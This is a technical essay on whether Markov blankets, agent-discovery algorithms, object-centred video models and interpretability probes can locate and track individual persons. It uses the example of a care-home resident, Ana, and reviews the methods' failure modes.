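In November 2023, Abram Demski published an argument against using Markov blankets as boundaries and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. The argument starts from a causal graph of the physical world in which each node describes what is in one small place at one time. A blanket is a set of these nodes. If an agent sits still or moves predictably, one can choose nodes that surround it at every moment. But almost anything worth calling an agent changes direction in response to what it encounters, so no fixed set of nodes will surround it wherever it goes.

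Suppose Ana comes to a fork in the corridor. If she smells soup, she turns right towards the dining room. Otherwise she turns left towards the garden, and the two are equally likely. Five minutes later she will be in one of those places, and whoever draws the boundary has to decide in advance which one to enclose.

| Places enclosed | If she turns left | If she turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | Ana is inside | Ana is outside, and an empty patch of floor is inside |
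| Right only | Ana is outside, and an empty patch of floor is inside | Ana is inside |
| Both | Ana and a patch of floor are inside | Ana and a patch of floor are inside |
| Neither | Ana is outside | Ana is outside |

Suppose she also carries 20 bits of hidden detail with her, like the moving pattern in the discussion of the flower. If the boundary encloses only the left-hand place, all 20 bits end up outside whenever she turns right, an average exfiltration of 10 bits. Enclosing both places stops this leak, but then her grandson becomes part of her if he walks through the place she isn't in. After ten such forks, there could be 1,024 places to enclose.

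Waiting to see which way Ana goes doesn't help, because, as Demski explained, whether a set of nodes is a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables. Once an observer knows every value, there is nothing left to learn, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket. One could instead use a graph with a node for Ana at each moment, wherever she is, but whoever built that graph must already have identified her and would no longer need a blanket to do it.

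Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow, because independence doesn't require the blanket to be a set of nodes in the original graph. It can be any random variable, including one calculated from the nodes by a complicated rule. The temperature of Ana's skin is such a variable. The rule uses the physical quantities on the left if she is on the left and those on the right if she is on the right, so the temperature has a definite value in either case. The same is true of the light reaching her eyes and the pressure on her feet.

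Demski accepted the point and withdrew his claim, writing that the argument had needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model. Critch's definition already calculates V, A, P and E from the complete state of the world, so it allows for variables that follow a person around. The four parts must account for everything, so Ana's position still has to belong to one of them. It could be part of E, in which case she changes it by walking and learns it by looking.

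Wentworth then raised the objection he had expected Demski to make. If we don't know where the agent will be, we don't know which function of the variables is the blanket, and if we do know which function it is, we have presumably located the agent already. Wentworth thought this objection was basically correct. He still believed that the boundaries of agents are roughly Markov blankets, but he thought the simplest version of the theory lacked an account of where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

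Demski is right about this, but his point leaves most of Wentworth's worry in place. Someone could know "the temperature of Ana's skin, wherever it is" without knowing whether she is in the garden. But to calculate that temperature from a physical description, a system needs a rule that can find Ana's skin in any state of the world, and such a rule is already most of a pointer to Ana. The independence condition could still be used to test a proposed rule or guide a search for one. The search would have a vast number of candidates, since there are about 10³⁰⁸ different yes-or-no functions of just ten yes-or-no variables. Many useless divisions would also pass the test. For example, if the whole world goes into the boundary and nothing is left inside or outside, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. Any search therefore needs further requirements, such as a small boundary and a non-empty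 inside.

Demski was more concerned about causation. Critch wants to speak of perceptions and actions, and Demski also liked the idea of a boundary having inputs and outputs. In the original graph, arrows show which variables affect which. A variable calculated from thousands of nodes doesn't come with arrows of its own, and Demski thought they would be hard to recover. He reported that Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised many further questions of this kind.

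Another participant suggested building a second, simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that every change to the physical variables corresponds to some change in the simpler model and has matching effects there. This works only if different physical ways of making the same change in the simpler model have the same results. For example, moving a heater closer to Ana or giving her a fever could each warm her skin by two degrees. If the simpler model contains only skin temperature, it will be wrong about the effects of at least one of them. To predict both correctly, it would also need a variable for her core temperature, and perhaps much more physiology.

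### One boundary or many

Philosophers and cognitive scientists had been arguing about Markov blankets for some years, mostly because of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free-energy principle holds that living things persist by keeping a certain measure of surprise low, and it uses Markov blankets to separate an organism from its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues accuse this literature of confusing models with the world they describe. They use "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables in a statistical model and "Friston blanket" for a supposed boundary in the world itself. They argue that the mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but that Friston blankets need extra assumptions that their supporters seldom state.

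Bruineberg and colleagues discuss a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a virtual "primordial soup" attract and repel one another until they form a blob. Friston made a graph of which particles affect which electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and traced the blanket around them. In a picture of the blob, the blanket looks somewhat like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the forces act only at short range. They also point out that Friston didn't justify leaving the Newtonian forces out of the graph, and that he decided which particles were internal before finding the blanket, which would have been different if he had started from a different particle.

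They also consider the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's spinal neurons can fire because the brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. If the command counts as internal, the spinal neurons belong to its blanket because they are a direct effect of it. The hammer belongs to the blanket too because it is another cause of that effect, like the loose wire and the bell. If the spinal neurons are internal instead, the blanket includes the leg's movement and anyone else who might kick the leg. Few people would want a definition that makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary.

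Critch's formulas avoid this difficulty because they measure how well the present predicts the next step and don't rely on knowing a later effect that two causes share. If the steps are short enough, the hammer's effect within one step is to stretch the tendon, which is part of the passive boundary, so the hammer stays outside.

They are more vulnerable to another of the paper's criticisms, that independence depends on the model. In a coarse model, the hammer acts on the spinal neurons directly. A finer model inserts a tendon, a muscle and a nerve signal between them, which moves the blanket. A model can always include a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. In principle, this criticism doesn't apply to Critch's definition either, because his four variables describe everything in the world. But nobody has such a description of a human being, and an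 AI system would have to look for Ana's boundary in a simplified model. Critch mentions compressed versions of his variables, which an organism or another observer might have in mind, but leaves them for a later post. Whether a boundary in the compressed model would match the one in the full description is an open question.

One of the dozens of commentaries published with the criticism of Friston replied that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to give a single boundary, and that needing extra assumptions doesn't make a boundary arbitrary or unreal. This seems fair when the question is about one known person. The distance to the edge of a forest depends on where one is standing, but it is still a fact about the forest. Similarly, a user who draws a line around Ana supplies the starting point that the mathematics lacks. The reply is less helpful for a system that has to find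 people for itself, because the system still needs a way to choose the starting point.

The philosopher Andy Clark had reached a similar view in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), a reply to Jakob Hohwy, who had used the blanket to argue that the mind ends at the sense organs. Clark agrees that living things need blankets, but denies that any of them has just one or keeps the same one for life. Each organ in a human body has its own blanket, and so does each cell within it. When someone puts on glasses or picks up a cane, one can draw a blanket around the person and the equipment together, and this larger system gets information that the body alone would not. If the person loses the cane, it becomes another object to search for. Clark thinks that even a notebook can count as part of a person's mind if she relies on it enough.

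Clark's most extreme case is the caterpillar. It crawls, eats leaves and cannot mate, but after its transformation it flies, drinks nectar and mates. He argues that no single arrangement of blankets lasts through the change, although the same animal survives it. He concludes that an agent is a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundary. A system that keeps track of Ana by matching today's boundary to last year's could therefore fail even though nothing has happened to her. It would be safer to follow the gradual change from each boundary to the next, as the flower criterion does with fine structure.

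The beginning and end of life are harder, because the boundary may not appear or disappear at a clear moment. A reader of Critch's post asked how to describe a baby that starts inside its mother and gradually becomes separate, or a dying person who loses the ability to act over several years. Infiltration and exfiltration are matters of degree, so they could capture such changes, but they would not determine the level at which a rule that protects persons should start or stop applying.

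Clark accepts that a particular purpose, at a particular moment, selects one definite blanket from the many available. Whoever specifies a person's boundary therefore has to state the purpose. A system that only has to prevent bruises and broken bones can treat Ana's cane as an ordinary object, but one that is supposed to protect her ability to get around should treat taking the cane away as something close to an injury.

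## Algorithms that look for agents and objects without labels

The blanket condition can test a boundary around Ana once somebody has proposed one. Several algorithms try to find boundaries without a proposal. They start from sensor recordings, experiments or video in which nobody has marked the people, and search for anything that behaves like an agent or holds together like an object.

### Clustering variables and testing for a blanket

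*Unsupervised agent discovery*, a method that appeared in December 2025, takes a table of numbers as its input. Each column is a variable, each row is a moment, and the columns have no names. In a care home, the columns might be the readings of a thousand sensors, with nothing to show which ones respond to Ana. The program then goes through five steps:

1. Drop the columns that hardly change.
2. Calculate the mutual information between the remaining columns, and group those that reveal most about each other into N clusters.
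3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak ε.
4. If the test fails, lower N and return to step 2.
5. Sort the variables in each cluster into senses, actions and inside, and treat everything else as environment.

In the symbols of Critch's definition, the test in step 3 is

I(Vₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Pₜ, Aₜ) ≤ ε

Given the cluster's present state, the next state of the surroundings should provide almost no information about the cluster's next internal state. The developer has so far tried this only on simulations of very simple controllers, and it went wrong in ways that would matter for people.

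Simulated agents quickly merge into one when they share resources or otherwise interact. Step 4 makes this likely because lowering N joins clusters together, so the program can fix a leak only by enlarging the boundary. Suppose Ana lives with her husband. Each minute, each of them is equally likely to get up or stay put, and their next moves match three times in four, even given everything recorded about Ana so far. The leak is 1 − H(0.75), or about 0.19 bits. If the tolerance is any smaller, the program merges the couple into one agent. With a larger tolerance, it could keep them apart, but it would also accept a boundary across which a stranger controls one of Ana's two-valued states half the time.

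The developer thought the merger made sense, since agents that affect each other aren't independent. But merging a couple would be a serious mistake, because anything one of them did to the other would happen inside their joint boundary. A rule against crossing people's boundaries would then not cover a husband who locks his wife in.

Clustering also merges agents that behave identically. The developer noticed this with solar panels that stand apart but respond to sunlight in the same way. Each panel's variables fully predict the others', so the algorithm groups them together, and the grouping passes the blanket test. The same might happen with heat-camera data from a congregation that stands and sits together. Better sensors would detect separate heartbeats and glances, which would be enough to distinguish the people in most crowds, but the number of people counted would then depend on the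 sensors.

The program tends to group variables incorrectly when they rarely change. Two variables can't share more information than either contains, and a variable that is active for one minute in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. A recording of Ana asleep would include her breathing and heartbeat but hardly any speech or walking, so the program might find a breathing object and leave out its voice and hands. The developer avoided the problem by rewriting the simulated agents to change state more often, but this can't be done with a patient in a coma.

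Real people pose a further difficulty because nobody can record the inside of a head in nearly enough detail. An unrecorded common cause, such as a heating timer, can also shift the boundary an algorithm finds.

One extension, which the developer has described but not built, would look for person variables directly. Suppose the program has already found both Ana and her carer. It could search the carer's internal variables for a memory m that helps to predict Ana's next action, for an observer who already knows everything else about the carer. A large value of

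I(m ; Ana's next action | the rest of the carer)

would suggest that m belongs to the carer's model of Ana. But m could also be the carer's memory of the lunch menu, which helps to predict whether Ana will go to the dining room. The measure finds information that is useful for predicting her without establishing that it is about her.

### Changing what actions do

An experiment can separate things that always appear together in a recording. If two worshippers always stand together, for example, someone can whisper to one of them that the service is over and see what the other does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a test of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same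 if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter changes how slippery the ice is or how often the cheese is on the right, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice the change.

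| Chance of landing where it steps | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese after stepping right | Cheese after stepping left | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

Unlike a clockwork mouse, a mouse that wants cheese switches direction as the table changes. Another experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse lands, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese, so the algorithm labels the cheese as the goal and the step as the decision.

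To do this in general, the algorithm pairs every variable with a *mechanism*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism behind the mouse's position. For each pair of mechanisms, the algorithm changes one, holds all the rest fixed and records whether the other responds. The result is a diagram of decisions and goals that shows which ones belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct if five assumptions hold.

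Suppose someone rewires the call button by Ana's bed so that it turns on the radio, and tells her. If she stops pressing it when she wants the carer, her policy has adapted. An embalmed body would not adapt to anything, so this test can distinguish deciding from staying the same, which Critch's definition could not. One failure proves little, though, because if Ana's memory is poor, she may keep pressing the button and still turn her head away from a spoon that is too hot.

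The test's result also depends on how much of a system's history one includes. A thermostat behaves the same way if someone turns its heater into a cooler, so by itself it doesn't count as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues regard human beings as perhaps the clearest example of agents, since people usually adapt when someone explains that their actions have new consequences. Rewiring one button is easy, but the complete procedure varies each variable while fixing all the others in every combination. With ten ordinary variables and ten mechanisms, all two-valued, this takes 20 × 2¹⁹, or about ten million, experiments. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster methods exist, but each experiment needs many repetitions, and a person's life doesn't repeat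 the way a mouse's trials do. Some of the experiments would be cruel. To find out whether Ana goes to chapel for its own sake or for the company, someone would have to keep everyone else away and make sure she knew no one else would be there. The proof also assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, but people sometimes choose worse ones.

The biggest limitation for locating persons is that the experimenter has to choose the variables first. "What Ana decides" must be one of them, and the experimenter must know how to measure and set it, so the algorithm can establish that Ana is an agent only after someone has found her. The choice of variables also affects the result. If the experimenter includes the mouse's position in the diagram but leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the position as the goal.

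The algorithm can also merge people who want the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot take turns acting and share a goal, which only the human can observe directly. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. It might likewise treat Ana and a carer who wanted only her comfort as one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to separate such agents by considering what each remembers when deciding, but leave this for later work.

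*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that a model with mechanism variables can contain an agent while essentially the same model without them does not. It drops these variables and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. Someone gradually losing the ability to act would then score lower from year to year, instead of ceasing to be an agent on a particular day.

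### Letting the parts change sides

Ana's soup is part of the room at noon and part of Ana an hour later. A program that gives each variable one label for the whole recording can't represent this. The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) lets the labels change. It takes measurements from many places over time, such as the temperature at each point along a burning fuse, and at every moment labels each measured element as environment, boundary or inside. An element can get from the environment to the inside only through the boundary, so the soup has to count as boundary, perhaps while it is in her mouth, before it counts as part of Ana.

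Behind the labels, the model has three small sets of summary variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside. Each next value is a weighted sum of present values, plus noise, and the model fixes some of the weights at zero:

- the next s depends on s and b
- the next b depends on s, b and z
- the next z depends on b and z

The measurement from an element labelled "inside" depends only on the summary z, and measurements from elements with the other two labels depend only on their own summaries. The algorithm alternates between relabelling the elements to fit the summaries and recalculating the summaries to fit the labels, until neither changes much. Every element has some blanket at every instant, so Beck and Ramstead need a reason to prefer one division over another. They look for the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. For each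 demonstration, they ran the algorithm at least ten times and showed the run with the best score.

The first demonstration is Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row and a ball swinging in at one end sends another out at the other. A method with fixed labels always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm mostly found one of two answers. In the more common one, the swinging balls are the object and the resting balls are the environment. In the other, the resting balls are the boundary between a ball swinging on one side, which is the object, and a ball swinging on the other, which is the environment.

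Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the toy in both ways. The more common answer is worrying for anyone who wants to follow an individual, because the algorithm follows the swing, so its object leaves one ball and continues in another at the far end of the row. At a dinner table, it might similarly follow "whoever is talking" from chair to chair.

For a burning fuse, the algorithm is right to follow the process. Critics had argued that blankets can't describe flames or living things, which constantly replace their matter. After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labels the burning zone as the object, moves the label along the fuse, and stops using it when the flame goes out. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as labeling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower. Oddly, the inside variable tracks the heat that the flame gives off, while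 the flame's position appears in the environment variable. Ana's position could also end up in the environment under Critch's definition.

In the last two demonstrations, the algorithm gives one thing several labels. The Lorenz attractor is the path of a single point that circles one region for a while and then crosses to another. The algorithm labels the point as the object in one region and as the environment in the other. Beck and Ramstead simulated a cell in a version of Lenia and allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects. It used five, because it labeled the membrane as a different object once it grew whip-like arms, and the nucleus as a different object when it tightened. By the same logic, the algorithm might give a new label to a person who falls asleep or a child who grows up, and it probably would give one to Clark's caterpillar.

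Beck and Ramstead accept that this version is unreliable for prediction. Its equations are linear, and when data stop coming in, its labels soon become equally likely. If Ana walked behind a screen, the algorithm would quickly lose track of which parts of the scene were hers.

### Slots that compete for an image

Object-centred video models take unlabelled video and divide each frame into regions, one for each object. They have had to handle occlusion from the start, because objects in ordinary video often pass behind one another. Most of these models use *slot attention*, a method from 2020.

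A vision network first turns each small patch of the frame into a list of numbers. The model also has a fixed number K of *slots*, each of which is another list of numbers. It calculates a score Mᵢⱼ for how well slot i matches patch j, and turns the scores into shares:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mₗⱼ)

The sum runs over all the slots, so each patch's attention adds up to one. If there are two slots and a patch scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, the first gets 88 per cent of its attention and the second gets 12. Each slot then updates itself from an average of the patches, weighted by its share of their attention, and this process usually repeats two or three times. Finally, the model tries to reconstruct the frame from the slots alone. Training uses no object labels, but the model can reconstruct the frame more accurately if patches that belong together share a slot.

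A slot's number doesn't identify the object in it. Shuffling the slots at the start shuffles the results in the same way and changes nothing else, so Ana may be in slot 3 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on YouTube clips in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 when the model's regions match the true ones and about 0 when the match is no better than chance. On single frames, a model that treated every frame separately scored 41.7, about the same as the 41.9 of SlotContrast, an established video model. When each slot had to stay with the same object for the whole clip, the frame-by-frame model scored 12.1 and SlotContrast scored 32.1.

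Video models usually keep the slot numbering steady by starting each frame from the previous frame's slots. Many also train a network to predict how the slots will change, but Li and colleagues found that SlotContrast did no worse with a plain copy of the old slots. Their own method finds the slots afresh in each frame and pairs them with the previous frame's by similarity. This needs no training and scored 30.1 on the YouTube clips, close to SlotContrast. But it can match only what is visible, so it can't recover Ana's identity if she walks behind a screen and comes out again.

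Training can encourage a slot to stay with its object, but that training may rely on the same assumption. *Internalizing Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning without Explicit Regularization* (2026) explains that the model VideoSAUR was trained as if every object's patches would still be visible in the next frame. SlotContrast and its successors, RandSF.Q and SmoothSA, instead learn to keep the contents of each numbered slot similar from frame to frame and different from those of the other slots.

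Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, argue that all these models fail for a common reason, which is that every slot has to take part in every frame. In their example, a kayaker disappears behind his capsized kayak. His slot has to claim something visible, so it claims the hull, and the description of the kayaker gradually turns into a description of the hull. When he reappears, a different slot picks him up. TSA gives each slot an activation α between 0 and 1 and updates it by the rule

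new state = α × (best match in this frame) + (1 − α) × (old state)

A low α also keeps the slot out of the reconstruction. After 20 frames of unrelated input, a slot retains about 67 per cent of its old state with α at 0.02, but only about 1 per cent with α at 0.2. The model can learn when to lower α without visibility labels, because training penalises active slots.

The scores below are averages over three training runs by Nguyen and colleagues. IDF1 measures how consistently one predicted identity stays with one real object, and HOTA combines this with how well the model finds the objects. Both run from 0 to 100. YouTube-VIS HQ has clips of up to 36 frames, while OVIS has crowded scenes of up to 500 frames in which objects often disappear.

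| Model | IDF1, YouTube-VIS HQ | IDF1, OVIS | HOTA, OVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 6.3 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| SlotContrast | 8.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| RandSF.Q (better version) | 19.3 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| SmoothSA | 16.2 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| TSA | 46.7 | 36.9 | 36.2 |

This is a very large improvement, though TSA still loses or confuses identities most of the time on OVIS. Its lead in tracking almost disappears on short computer-generated clips. On MOVi-C, for example, TSA scored 34.9 on HOTA and 32.7 on IDF1, while a version of RandSF.Q scored 33.9 and 33.1. In a single run on OVIS, TSA's IDF1 fell from 38.9 for objects that never disappeared to 22.0 for those gone for more than 20 frames, while SmoothSA's fell from 2.6 to 0.9.

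The improvement for objects that never disappeared suggests that better memory isn't the whole explanation. The models had 22 slots on OVIS, and when a scene contains fewer objects than slots, the older models still have to assign part of the scene to every spare slot, so they may split objects that are in full view. In another single-run test, adding only the penalty on active slots raised TSA's HOTA from 7.9 to 26.9, which fits this explanation.

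A spare slot could take Ana's legs and leave her head and arms to another slot. None of these scores counts split bodies separately, so they don't show how often this happens. Suppose two people each cover 100 patches. If the model cuts one of them in half, it creates a third person, and the adjusted Rand index is about 75. The index is almost the same, about 74, if the model finds only two people but gets the boundary between them slightly wrong, giving each person seven of the other's patches.

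Some models handle surplus slots by merging those with very similar contents or removing duplicates, which might merge two nurses in the same uniform. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that these methods use only the current frame, where an object behind a screen looks the same as an absent one, so they release the slot that held the hidden object's identity.

Longer absences are harder still. At 25 frames a second, 500 frames last 20 seconds. An hour's lunch lasts 90,000 frames, and the average activation of Ana's slot would have to stay below eight millionths for half of her stored state to survive it. She may also come back in a different cardigan, and Nguyen and colleagues list gradual changes in appearance as an unsolved problem. Earlier models use one list of numbers for both an object's appearance and its identity, while *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) separates the two. An earlier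 method, Invariant Slot Attention, separates an object's identity from its position and size, according to *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025).

The same overview describes SlotFormer, which predicts the future states of slots and so turns them into a simple world model. If one of its slots kept tracking Ana, that slot would be close to a ready-made person variable. But slot models group things by how they look and move, so a shop dummy could get a slot as easily as Ana.

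As its developer has suggested, unsupervised agent discovery could use slots to supply variables that travel with their objects, then run the blanket test on those variables. An experiment like the one with the call button might then separate Ana from the dummy. However, any mistakes in the slots would carry over into the blanket test. If a slot switched from Ana to her neighbour halfway through the recording, the test would be using data that described Ana in the first half and her neighbour in the second.

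## Finding persons in the activations of trained networks

Slot models have to identify objects from video, but a large language model can already answer questions about people. If the carer tells one that Ana has a bad hip and her neighbour Ruth has a cough, it can identify which of them might struggle with the stairs, so something inside it must distinguish between the two women. Researchers can look for this distinction directly, because they can read every number the network calculates.

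A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains a list of numbers, typically about 4,000. Every layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it, so the list is a running total. Engineers call it the *residual stream*, and its values at a given layer are the network's *activations* there. The computational linguist Denis Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, describes it as a working memory that outsiders can inspect and edit at any point.

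A search for "persons" in these activations could have four targets: the category of persons, a named individual such as a famous athlete, a character in a passage, or the user. When the carer writes about Ana, the carer is the user and Ana is someone in the text. A network could represent one of these well and another badly, so each needs its own evidence.

### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

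Most searches begin with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property off the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents the people it reads about as old or young. They collect texts, label the person in each one, record the activations h at some token, and choose a list of weights w so that

p(old) = σ(w · h)

comes out near 1 for old people and near 0 for young ones. The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations. If the probe also works on new texts, the network's activations contain the information in an easily readable form. The network may still make no use of it, as Paperno points out.

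The probe may also have done the work itself. If the texts mention only 200 people, it could simply learn from their names that Ana is old and Ben is young. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe in two steps: assign every distinct word a random label, then relabel the whole dataset accordingly. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so the interesting quantity is

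selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

This control assumes that random labels have nothing to do with the activations, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The paper's probe got 74 per cent of random labels right, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was unusually selective. An activation that records which word it belongs to contains enough information to look up that word's label, random or not. Activations at a person's name will nearly always record the name, so it is safer to test a probe on people whose names were not in its training data.

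A probe finds only what somebody thought of labelling. A *sparse autoencoder* produces its own list of candidates by learning to rebuild each list of activations x from a large dictionary of directions d:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

The number a₁ is how active the first entry is, and b is a constant. The dictionary has more entries than x has numbers, but training minimises

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (number of active entries)

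so only a few entries are active at any one token. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is most active and guess what it stands for. If an entry is active on text about nurses and almost nothing else, they might call it a nurse feature. That label is a hypothesis about the entry, and the network may not use the entry in the way the label suggests.

To test this, researchers change the candidate and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can add a direction to the activations (h + αd, where α sets the strength), remove it, or transplant activations from one text into another. If a direction represents old age, adding it should change which exercise class the model recommends for Ana but not its answer about her nationality. Many networks behave oddly after any large change to their activations, so the standard control is to add a random direction of the same length.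 A direction for an unrelated property is a better control because it shows whether the effect is specific. A successful intervention shows only that the direction affects the output in the situations tested.

### The category "person"

In 2020, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, examined whether two early language models, ELMo and BERT, had sorted people into a category of their own. An ordinary probe can't answer this, because its labels tell it which categories to look for. They therefore told their probe only whether a phrase named something specific, such as a person, a date or a company, or was some other noun phrase. But they gave it 32 hidden classes to work with:

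p(named) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · h))

The sum runs over the classes, so a high score in any one of them is enough. The probe can put people in one class and dates in another, though its training doesn't specify that they differ. Extra terms in training encouraged the probe to use many classes and to assign each phrase clearly to one.

They then compared the classes with human labels, using a score that is 1 when a class contains all the people and nothing else. ELMo scored 0.81 for people and BERT only 0.48, because BERT tended to group people with countries and nationalities. Neither model separated out laws or languages, which scored 0.02 or lower. A version of BERT given words without their context revealed almost nothing about the categories.

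An ordinary probe with the labels scored 0.87 across all the types of name in BERT, while the probe without them scored about 0.5. BERT's activations contained much more information about these types than its most prominent groupings suggest. This matters for the pointers problem because a distinction that someone can extract from a model may not belong to the model's own ontology. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may have had trouble because it splits rare words, including many names, into pieces. They also warn that their method can miss structure that exists, so BERT's low score doesn't show that it lacked a concept of a person. Both models are very old and far smaller than those in use today.

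### Named individuals

In 2021, researchers found single neurons in the image model CLIP that responded to particular people. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) later reported dictionary entries for famous individuals in a language model. The best-known entry from this kind of work responds to the Golden Gate Bridge rather than to a person. Paperno notes that it is active on descriptions in English, the same content in other languages, and pictures. When researchers strengthen it, the model begins to describe itself as the bridge, so the entry evidently doesn't determine which thing is the bridge.

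Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for something simpler than a variable for each individual. They wanted to know whether a model represents the fact that it can recall anything about a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each dictionary entry, they calculated

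score = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

An entry that was active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. Only entries that scored well on all four kinds of thing were kept, which ruled out entries about basketball alone. The best ones were in the middle layers. One entry for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

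The interventions mostly worked as predicted. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names, and compared the results with those from ten random entries. When they strengthened the "unknown" entry, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed its direction from the network's weights, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" entry reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The pushes were large, about twice the length of the activations. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

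They also found part of the reason. Certain components in later layers fetch facts about a name by attending to its last token, and they attend to it more when the name is known. Strengthening the "unknown" entry reduced this attention even when the name was famous.

This is good evidence that the models track whether they recognise a name, but much weaker evidence that they have variables for individuals, because the same entry is active on both LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Recognition also depends on the training data. Ana isn't famous, so a model would presumably treat her full name as unknown, and anything it represents about her has to come from what the carer tells it.

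### Characters in a passage

Suppose the carer writes, "Ana has a bad hip. Ruth has a cough." The model must associate the bad hip with Ana and the cough with Ruth. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short passages, such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model that has matched each person to the right country will answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in.

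They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one tag and Bob and Thailand another, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. They also proposed that it attaches a tag by simple addition:

activation at a name = (part for the name) + (part for the tag)

If so, one can measure the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second name over 500 passages and subtracted the average at the first name. The names changed from passage to passage, so they averaged out, leaving the difference between the tags. Feng and Steinhardt could then swap the tags without changing the names or countries. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model, still answered according to the original passage, after correcting for its bias towards particular answers.

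| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the tags on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the tags on the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same changes with random vectors of equal length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

One swap makes the model place Alice in Bangkok, and a second swap cancels the first. Random vectors have no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model joined attributes to people by another method.

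The tags are not specific to people. Feng and Steinhardt took tags from passages about coloured shapes and put them into passages about three people and their countries. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from passages of the same kind and about 0.3 for random ones. Tags from short biographies did worse, at 0.47. A tag seems to record roughly "the second one mentioned". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), by Qin Dai and colleagues, found a small set of directions that mainly encodes the order in which things appear, and showed that changing the activations along those directions changes which attribute goes with which entity. But moving the activations to different positions in the text hardly affected Feng and Steinhardt's results, so the tag stays with the name when the name moves.

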